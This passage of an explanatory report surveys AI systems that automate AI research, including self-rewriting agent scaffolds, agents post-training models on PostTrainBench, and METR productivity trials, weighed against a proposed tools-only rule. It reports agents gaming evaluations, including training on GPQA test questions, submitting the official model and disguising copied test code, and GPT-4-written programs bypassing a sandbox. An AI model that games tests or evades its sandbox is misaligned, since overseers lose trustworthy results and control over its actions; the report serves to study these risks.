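AlphaEvolve divides the work as Eureka does, although Google calls it a coding agent. The language model proposes changes, and a fixed program runs the code and decides what to show the model next. Having a person relay the model's outputs would take longer than with Eureka because there are more attempts. FunSearch, an earlier system of this type, used millions of language model outputs, whereas AlphaEvolve can work with thousands. If each output took one minute to relay, a person would need about eight working years for a million outputs, but only two weeks for 5,000. A better model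 needs fewer attempts, so a tools-only rule may delay this kind of search less as tools improve.

### Learning rules that people did not write

AlphaEvolve has also rewritten training procedures. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, it started from a standard program that searches for them by gradient descent, as in training a neural network. It made 15 changes to the program, altering the optimizer, the initial values and the loss function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case in 56 years.

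Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a computer discover a complete learning rule for agents. Their work, published in *Nature*, uses one neural network, the meta-network, to train others. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and calculates a loss, which is the quantity the agent's training tries to reduce. If θ stands for the agent's weights and φ for those of the meta-network, learning happens on two levels:

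- θ moves in the direction that reduces the loss defined by φ.
- φ moves in the direction that makes agents trained with that loss perform better.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the training it provides is useless at first. Hundreds of agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment, and their performance is used to adjust it. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody defined in advance. During the search, some of these predictions came to indicate that large rewards were coming, or how varied the agent's future choices would be.

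The team discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it on two collections of games not used in the search, then added those collections to discover a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. The rules beat or rivalled the best human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks and also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search. Using more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

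An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic human ideas in the field, such as estimating how much future reward a situation will bring.

Oh and colleagues' search used no language model. The system produced a network, a calculation determined each adjustment, and ordinary software carried it out. A person starts the run once, as with any training run, so there is no later step at which human approval would make sense. The discovery system is a tool, even though it trains hundreds of agents during the search. A tools-only rule that covered only the systems doing the research would allow it, but a rule against training agents would forbid it.

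Language models can now do similar work in readable code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which a model rewrites the learning rule while the agent's network, the optimizer and the other training settings stay fixed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) applies such a search to three widely used algorithms. Some of the new versions complete tasks on which the original code fails, and similar ideas appeared in separate searches. A researcher could understand such a rule and reuse it in another project, which is much harder with the weights of a meta-network.

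### Practice tasks and simulated worlds

Agents also need suitable tasks to practise on. When the algorithm compares attempts at the same task with their average, the agent learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. With eight attempts and a probability p of success in each, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 8% when p is 1%, and over 99% when p is 50%. A tool that writes tasks of the right difficulty can therefore make the same number of attempts more than ten times as informative. The tasks soon become too easy for the agent, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

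A language model can write training tasks for agents as code, with automatic checks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model can also either choose the agent's actions or supply the environment's response and the reward. In the second role, the model only predicts results, such as what a command would print. A Scientist AI that predicted the results of actions accurately could therefore serve as a training environment for agents without acting itself.

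An agent trained in such an artificial environment may also learn whatever the environment gets wrong about reality. Li and colleagues find that developers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but much weaker ones for judging how varied, complex or realistic it is.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that turns published research into tasks on which agents can practice training AI. The pipeline collects papers from seven leading conferences and selects those that seem to contain a usable dataset or test. It also takes tasks from an existing evaluation platform. AI agents then find the data, install the necessary software and check that each test runs.

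The pipeline produced 315 working environments from 547 candidates and kept 281. It dropped tasks with unstable scores and tasks on which a stronger model did not beat a weaker one by at least 10 percentage points. In each environment, an agent has to train a small model to do better at the task.

A language model used as a tool can do some of this work. It can judge from a paper's summary whether the paper offers a dataset, and a fixed program can apply the filters. Getting someone else's old research code to run is harder to do this way, because each step depends on the last error message. A person would have to relay every command and error, probably with similar results but much more slowly.

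### Training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can train a model without help. An agent receives a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single specialised chip, but no starter code or training data. It must not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correct request to another program).

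Rank and colleagues compare the results with the official versions that the base models' developers trained for general use. *TrainExplorer* (2026) adds scores for newer models:

| How the base models were prepared | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5% |
| No further training, but worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
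| Training by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| Training by TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Official training by the developers | 51.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, closed 36% of the gap between no further training and official training. By November, TrainExplorer had closed 72%. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so agents have probably closed more of the gap than this.

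Early gains are easy because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which is why worked examples alone raise the score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% largely by teaching models to follow instructions. The comparison with official training is also uneven. Developers can use thousands of chip-hours, but they want a model that is good at many things, while the agent trains for one test. On function calling, an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B model to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version. Agents work by calling other software, so this agent trained a model in a skill that agents need.

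In this benchmark, the agent chooses and carries out every step. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The first full training run timed out, so the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. After 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, the score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. If a person had carried out each turn for the agent, adding one minute per turn, the job would have taken about 19% longer. That delay might not have lowered the score much, even within the ten-hour limit, because this agent's average results stopped improving after roughly five hours. But someone would have had to sit at the computer all day for each of the 28 combinations of model and test.

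A person who knew the field could also have improved the result. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and spent their time adjusting the data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. To address this narrow choice of methods, TrainExplorer first lists possible strategies from more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time to identify what helps. It scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same language model in an ordinary scaffold.

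In a separate test on one base model, TrainExplorer scored 37.8% with the list and 32.5% without it. A tool could draw up such a list for a human researcher just as well, and changing one thing at a time requires no AI. Much of the improvement over the ordinary scaffold therefore came from methods that would also be available in tool mode.

Gao and colleagues used the same benchmark to test agents trained on their 281 tasks. They recorded leading models working on the tasks and kept 324 sessions in which the work was sound and the model being trained improved. They then trained two smaller models to imitate these sessions. One model's score rose from 7.7% to 16.5%, and the other's from 13.1% to 30.0%. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, the larger model slightly outperformed GPT-5.5.

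People working in tool mode could probably have produced those recordings. Each of the 324 sessions lasted at most five hours, so together they took no more than 1,620 hours, which is less than a working year for one person. Relaying the commands by hand would take longer, and many sessions would fail and have to be thrown away, but a small team could probably still finish in a few months. A tools-only rule would therefore slow the collection of this type of training data without making it impractical. Only the final step, training a model to act on its own, clearly requires somebody to break the rule.

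### When a person would have changed the result

Human approval could have improved some PostTrainBench runs by stopping agents from cheating. One agent loaded questions from GPQA, a science test, into its training data and wrote in a code comment that the repetition was "to overfit to GPQA". Another gave up on training and submitted the official model. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer in March, also cheated most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case, it added a suffix to the names of functions copied from a test, which made the copying harder to notice. A person approving the scripts would have caught the obvious cases, but only by reading each script before running it. Rank and colleagues gave runs flagged for cheating the untrained model's score, so preventing the cheating might even have raised the agents' results.

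People also matter more where no program can score the result. In a variation on Eureka, Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by having people watch it and describe what should change. GPT-4 turned the comments into new reward functions, so human judgement became part of the training signal. The resulting humanoid was slower than the one trained for the automatic score, but it moved more safely and steadily, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

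The other experiments depended on automatic scores that were quick to compute. Eureka's simulator lets a robot learn up to a thousand times faster than older methods, which made it practical to try hundreds of rewards. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Each success was also limited to one robot skill, one piece of software, or one test at a time.

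People also chose the goals, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. A search that finishes in days may therefore follow months of human preparation, and a better tool or an outer loop does not automatically remove the need for it.

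AI research has more ready-made scores than most fields. A program can measure whether code runs, how fast a model trains and how many test questions it gets right. Gao and colleagues obtained 281 practice tasks largely by reusing tests that other researchers had published. Automatic scores are much harder to find for choosing a research direction. Tools can therefore help design training for experiment-running agents long before they can do so for agents that decide which experiments are worth running.

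## Experiments in which models write the code of agents

A scaffold works as soon as somebody starts it, without the training run that a training setup needs to yield an agent. The same tool can write the scaffold and serve as the model inside it.

### A text predictor in a ten-line loop

Tallinn's "master" program for acting on an oracle's answers takes about ten lines when the oracle is a language model:

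```
log = INSTRUCTIONS + goal
for step in range(40):
    text = model(log, stop="RESULT:")
    log = log + text
    if "DONE" in text:
        break
    command = text_after("RUN:", text)
    result = run_in_shell(command, time_limit=60)
    log = log + "RESULT:" + shorten(result)
print(log)
```

The first line starts a log, which is the system's only memory. `INSTRUCTIONS` is a paragraph telling the model to write each command after the word RUN, and to write DONE when it has reached the goal. A pure text predictor doesn't reliably follow instructions, so for such a model the paragraph would instead be the opening of a transcript of a skilled programmer working at a terminal, and the model would predict how it continues. The second line allows at most forty steps.

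The third line sends the whole log to the model and gets back the next piece of text, cut off at the word RESULT because the model would otherwise make up the output of its own command. The fourth line adds the text to the log, and the fifth and sixth end the loop if the text contains DONE. The seventh extracts the command. The eighth runs it on a real computer for up to a minute, and is the only line that acts on anything outside the program. The ninth shortens the output and adds it to the log, so that the model's next prediction takes it into account. The last line shows the user what happened.

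### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and within weeks somebody had reportedly connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. GPT-3 was badly suited to this because it had learned to continue text rather than finish tasks. It could also read only about 1,500 words at a time, so a few long results would push the goal out of its input.

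OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about three weeks two programs that called its models in a loop had become famous. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, took a few goals from the user and had GPT-4 choose commands such as searching the web or writing a file. By default the user had to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" removed this step, so a single setting turned something close to a tool into an agent. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a short script organised around a to-do list. It used one prompt to have the model carry out the first task, another to add tasks based on the result, and a third to put the list in order.

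AutoGPT and BabyAGI were not much use for real work. AutoGPT often repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished, and ran up charges without completing anything. BabyAGI could add tasks faster than it completed them.

By late 2024, models had improved enough for a very simple loop to do some useful work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent only slightly more elaborate than the ten lines above. The agent had one function for running shell commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model, it fixed 20% of the bugs in a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

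### Models that write scaffolds

Researchers had already begun asking language models to write better scaffolds. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes any other program and a way to score it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

An improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code. That requires a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues defined as the average score of the programs an improver produces:

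score(I) = average of u(I(s)) over the practice tasks

Here, s is the starting program for a task, I(s) is the improver's version of it, and u is the task's scoring function. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this number, and the new version does the rewriting in the next round. Scoring takes a lot of computation, because each candidate improver has to run on every practice task and call GPT-4 again for each one.

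The practice task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits when some of the data are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on unseen cases started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only 12% of the runs with GPT-3.5 improved by 3% or more, because the model's code was too simple or wrong, though its ideas were often reasonable.

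Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that GPT-4 had written over four rounds and tried it on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them, by between 1.5 points on an assignment problem and 54 points on a logic puzzle, where the score rose from 21% to 75%. Some of GPT-4's designs resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021, so it was not simply copying them.

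The original improver is a tool, because it requests a batch of candidates, picks one by a fixed rule and stops. Many of GPT-4's replacements keep their best attempts and build on them, which makes them more like agents. Of GPT-4's 10,000 rewrites, 0.42% appeared to bypass a sandbox (a barrier that limits what code can do), typically with a comment about efficiency. An explicit warning made no significant difference. A person reading the code could easily spot these changes, but a tool can evidently write an agent with fewer limits than its user intended, even without a hidden goal.

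*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave GPT-4 more freedom. GPT-4 started with an archive of agents designed by people and a framework of under 100 lines of code for calling a model and formatting prompts. In each round, it read the archive, described a new idea, wrote it as code and revised the code twice. A program then tested the design on sample questions. If the code produced errors, the program returned the error messages to GPT-4 for up to five rounds of repairs. The program then added the design and its score to the archive. The designs ran on GPT-3.5 to save money.

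After 30 rounds in each subject, the best designs scored as follows:

| Test | Best design by people | Best design by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that the last two gains were small because GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge, which no arrangement of prompts can supply. A run cost about $300, most of it for testing. The designs for mathematics also raised the best score on another set of mathematics problems from 44% to 70%, and on reading comprehension from 66 to 72, but they did not help with science. When GPT-4 started with an empty archive, its best mathematics design scored even higher, at 67.5%.

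These designs answered single questions and stopped, so most were closer to tools than to agents, despite the paper's title. A person could also have easily run the search by hand. Each round takes at most eight messages to GPT-4 (one for the design, two for revisions and five for repairs), so 30 rounds take at most 240 messages, or four hours if relaying each one takes a minute.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

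Zhang and colleagues removed the separation between the program that writes and the program that it improves. A coding agent edits code, and its own scaffold is code, so it can try to edit itself. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the simple one with two functions. It then repeats four steps:

1. A program picks an agent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the agent failed and describes one feature that would help.
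3. The agent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, then fifty more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt another 140. Every agent that still works joins the archive.

The program chooses agents with probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With four offspring the weight falls to 0.1, and an agent without offspring that solves only 20% of its tasks gets about 0.05. The search therefore favours good agents but sometimes returns to poor ones, whose changes may turn out to be useful later.

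After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. It could view part of a file and replace a single passage, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. It roughly matched the best open agent that people had written around the same model, which solved 51% of the same tasks. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. A second run on Polyglot, a test with exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

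Zhang and colleagues tested whether it mattered that the editor improved too by repeating the search with the original agent making every change. This version reached 39%, achieving 19 of the 30 points at less than half the cost. Another version, which kept no archive and always edited the latest agent, reached only 23% because one bad change made every later agent worse.

A similar system from 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, raised its score on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified from 17% to 53%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the system uses the best agent so far to make the next edits to the agent's code.

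The 2026 successors to these systems learn more from each test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems usually based each change on one agent's failure at one task. Their system also compares the same agent on two tasks, which helps to separate a general weakness from bad luck, and two agents on the same task, so that the one that failed can borrow from the one that succeeded.

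Liu and colleagues allowed only 200 task attempts and 24 edits, using a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They compared the result with that of an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well their descendants do:

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
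| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The two systems differ by three tasks on SWE-bench, which could easily be chance. The Polyglot gain is much larger, and a test on all 225 tasks confirmed it. The Mendel runs took 96 and 40 hours on eight specialised chips. If a chip cost $3 an hour, the runs would cost about $2,300 and $1,000, a small fraction of the price of the 2025 run.

The gains also carried over to another benchmark and a larger model. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, from 16.7% to 26.7%. When Liu and colleagues ran the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, its score rose from 45% to 75%.

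Other work gives agents more control over the process. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a search in which a coding agent decides which old scaffolds and logs to read and how much to rewrite. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agents can also change the procedure that improves them, which stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists one agent, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own scaffold while working on a task.

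### Rewriting an agent that does AI research

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on an agent that runs AI research experiments. The agent receives a program and a score to raise, and keeps editing and testing the program until it has used up a fixed budget. Its tasks include training models, devising algorithms and improving other agents' scaffolds.

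A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't do better just by using more resources.

The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while a research agent that the authors' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside tests, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites.

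Comparing eight days with two years exaggerates what the search achieved, because the search started from a stripped-down version of an agent that Weco's team had already built, and the agent doing the rewriting was Weco's current product. Still, the search found improvements to an AI research agent that the team had not found.

An intelligence explosion would require each improved agent to be better at making the next one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an improved agent in charge of the rewriting. The agent found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than Weco's agent. More runs would have been too expensive.

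### Scaffold or model?

Something made agents useful between AutoGPT and the coding agents of 2026, and both scaffolds and models had changed. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test, because they put different models into the same scaffolds:

| Test | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
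| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered most. All three models did about equally badly in the starting scaffold and differed clearly only in the evolved one. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score slightly more than the whole evolutionary search did, and the evolved scaffold then added only about a point. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but on Polyglot the improvements seem mostly to have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

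Over a longer period, scores on SWE-bench tasks rose 58.3 points, from 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simple scaffold to 78.3% for Qwen3.6 in Liu and colleagues' evolved scaffold. If the model changes first, the score reaches 68.3% before any evolution, which leaves 10 points, or 17% of the gain, for the scaffold. If the scaffold changes first, Claude's score rises from 20% to 50%, which is 51% of the gain. These figures are approximate because the two groups used different samples of tasks and possibly different starting scaffolds. They suggest that scaffolds account for between a sixth and a half of the progress. The share depends on the order because a better model makes some features of a scaffold unnecessary.

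Training models to act does not account for all of the rest, since newer models also know more and reason better. Experiments that isolate this training find gains similar to those from scaffolds. In He and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning added 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents train other models, learning from recorded sessions raised the scores of Gao and colleagues' two models by 9 and 17 points. TrainExplorer's scaffold raised another model's score by 7. No experiment has varied scaffold, general ability and training to act separately, so dividing the gains among them more exactly would be guesswork.

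The two kinds of improvement also help with different tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, asked whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If a system solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

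If a system's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts barely changes, because success is nearly certain either way. A problem with p = 0 stays unsolved however often the system tries, so only a gain that remains over many attempts extends the range of problems the system can solve.

On a test of Chinese criminal law, a small model with an optimised scaffold scored 16 points higher on a single attempt than a model six times its size with a plain scaffold. With 64 attempts, the small model scored 4 points lower. Over 128 attempts at hard questions that require combining several documents, a small model scored 71% without an optimised scaffold and between 71% and 73% with two optimised scaffolds, while a model four times as large reached 78%.

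Scaffolds did extend what a model could do on some tasks that required gathering information. For one question about a film producer, the plain scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for a name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest tasks, none of the scaffolds that Kim and colleagues selected did better than a larger model or one allowed to reason for longer. A good scaffold would therefore make an agent more reliable, but how difficult its tasks could be would depend mainly on the model inside it.

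### When the tool becomes the agent's reasoning

In the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 wrote programs that called GPT-4. Whatever GPT-4 had learned about algorithms was available to each new program from its first run, without any training. A better model's abilities are also available immediately when someone puts it into an existing scaffold, which may require changing only one line of code. Hu and colleagues' best designs for a set of visual puzzles solved about 13% of the puzzles with GPT-3.5, and one of those designs solved 48% with a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet.

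An agent that learns from scratch gets much less from the tool that designed its training. GPT-4 wrote Eureka's reward functions, but the robot hands started with untrained networks and learned only from the rewards and the simulator. The robots gained none of GPT-4's knowledge of programming or chemistry. A better version of GPT-4 would not improve a trained robot unless somebody retrained the robot.

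Somebody with access to a strong tool therefore needs only a scaffold to turn it into an agent, not chips for a training run. A scaffold written in the first year of a rule that allows only tools could run on the tools available in the tenth year.

The transfer isn't always complete. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45% of the SWE-bench tasks in Liu and colleagues' starting scaffold, compared with 68% for Qwen3.6, even though they regard DeepSeek as the stronger model. A tool never trained to act might lose even more. Its owner could recover some of the loss by adapting the scaffold, as Liu and colleagues did, or by training the tool further, which would require chips.

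### Writing the code by hand

The later experiments used agents to write agents, but the amount of writing was small:

| Experiment | What wrote the code | New versions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4, called by a fixed program | 25–30 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent under revision | 80 |
| Liu and colleagues | The agent under revision | 24 |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A separate research agent | 99 |

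A person could ask a tool for each of these changes, read the answer and paste it into the scaffold. At an hour per change, 99 changes would take less than three working weeks. The person might also reject bad changes. In Zhang and colleagues' run, only about half of the new agents could still edit code.

Testing is a much bigger obstacle, because measuring how well an agent works normally means running it. Under a strict tools-only rule, a person would have to carry out every command. Zhang and colleagues' run involved roughly 2,900 task attempts. If each attempt took forty commands and each command took a minute to relay, the testing would take one person about a working year. Liu and colleagues' 200 attempts would take one person a little over three weeks, or a laboratory with ten people relaying commands a few days. A tools-only rule would have made Zhang and colleagues' method impractical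 for one person but would only have slowed down Liu and colleagues' method.

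## Trials comparing assisted and autonomous research work

Experiments with training setups and scaffolds test what an AI system can produce. The effect of a tools-only rule also depends on how much AI in tool mode speeds up people's work, and how much more agent mode speeds it up. The smaller the extra speedup from agent mode, the closer T_tools is to T_free and the less time the rule gains.

### Experienced developers in 2025

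The best-known trial comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers averaged five years of experience with their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and did not have to use them. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

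The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. S came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI slowed the developers down.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developer believed it had taken 48. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about how AI affected their speed.

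Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and asking the AI and checking its answer takes 30. If the answer is no good, the developer starts again by hand. With a success rate of 44%, the average time is 30 + 0.56 × 60 = 64 minutes, slightly longer than without AI. At 80%, it is 42 minutes, which is 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. Results like this can therefore go out of date quickly as AI becomes more reliable.

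Earlier trials had found large time savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in 56% less time with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. This was almost purely tool mode, but the task was short and self-contained, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

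The 2025 trial is harder to classify. Cursor could answer questions in a chat window, but it also had an agent that edited files and ran commands. The 19% figure covers both uses, so it doesn't measure the effect of non-agentic use alone. It also comes from only 16 people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects in medicine and economics do, and concludes that repeated trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

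### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures a poor guide to the real effect and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

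By then many developers used agents and did not want to do half of their work without them, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

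Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can badly distort the measured speed-up. A developer might have eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten together take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a speed-up of 2. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the totals are 40 and 36 hours, a speed-up of only 1.1.

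One developer in the first trial had already withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large open-ended projects where AI might have helped more (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial, finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high values.

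A trial can also err in the opposite direction, overstating the speed-up from AI, if its control group has grown used to working with AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that such engineers are slower without AI than engineers were before language models existed. It imagines a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20 without AI. Under a tools-only rule, this slowdown would be real, because researchers who suddenly lost their agents might at first work more slowly than people who had never had them.

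Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and others ran several agents at once, so they could not easily report how long each task took.

### What people say they gain

METR has also tried methods that need no control group. Its *Notes* describe a study that used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. The staff were working in agent mode, so the transcripts provide little evidence of how the same people would have done with a non-agentic tool.

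Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked three versions of a question about how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on an analysis worth 10 points. With AI, the analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other 10 building a data display that would have taken 80 hours without AI but is worth only 1 point. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3, but the value has risen by only 10%. Forecasts of T_tools and T_free need a measure closer to value, because doing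 unimportant work faster doesn't help an agent developer.

Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents also used both chatbots and agents, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two either.

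### A fixed task for everyone

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same AI research task, so they couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

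This is the most relevant trial so far, because the task is AI research and the models are recent. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, not AI with no AI. The trial also doesn't show why Fable 5 did better. People in tool mode would keep much of the gain if it came from better suggestions, but a tools-only rule would remove much of it if it came from the model's ability to work longer without help.

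### People and agents with the same budget

Other comparisons set agents against unassisted people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks when both had little time, but lost when both had a lot.

In July, METR (2026) turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person below that budget and less above it. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The starting record was about 86 seconds. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

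METR then gave several models the same starting program and continuous access to powerful chips. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but even the best horizon was about $3,000, equivalent to a gain of just over 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest.

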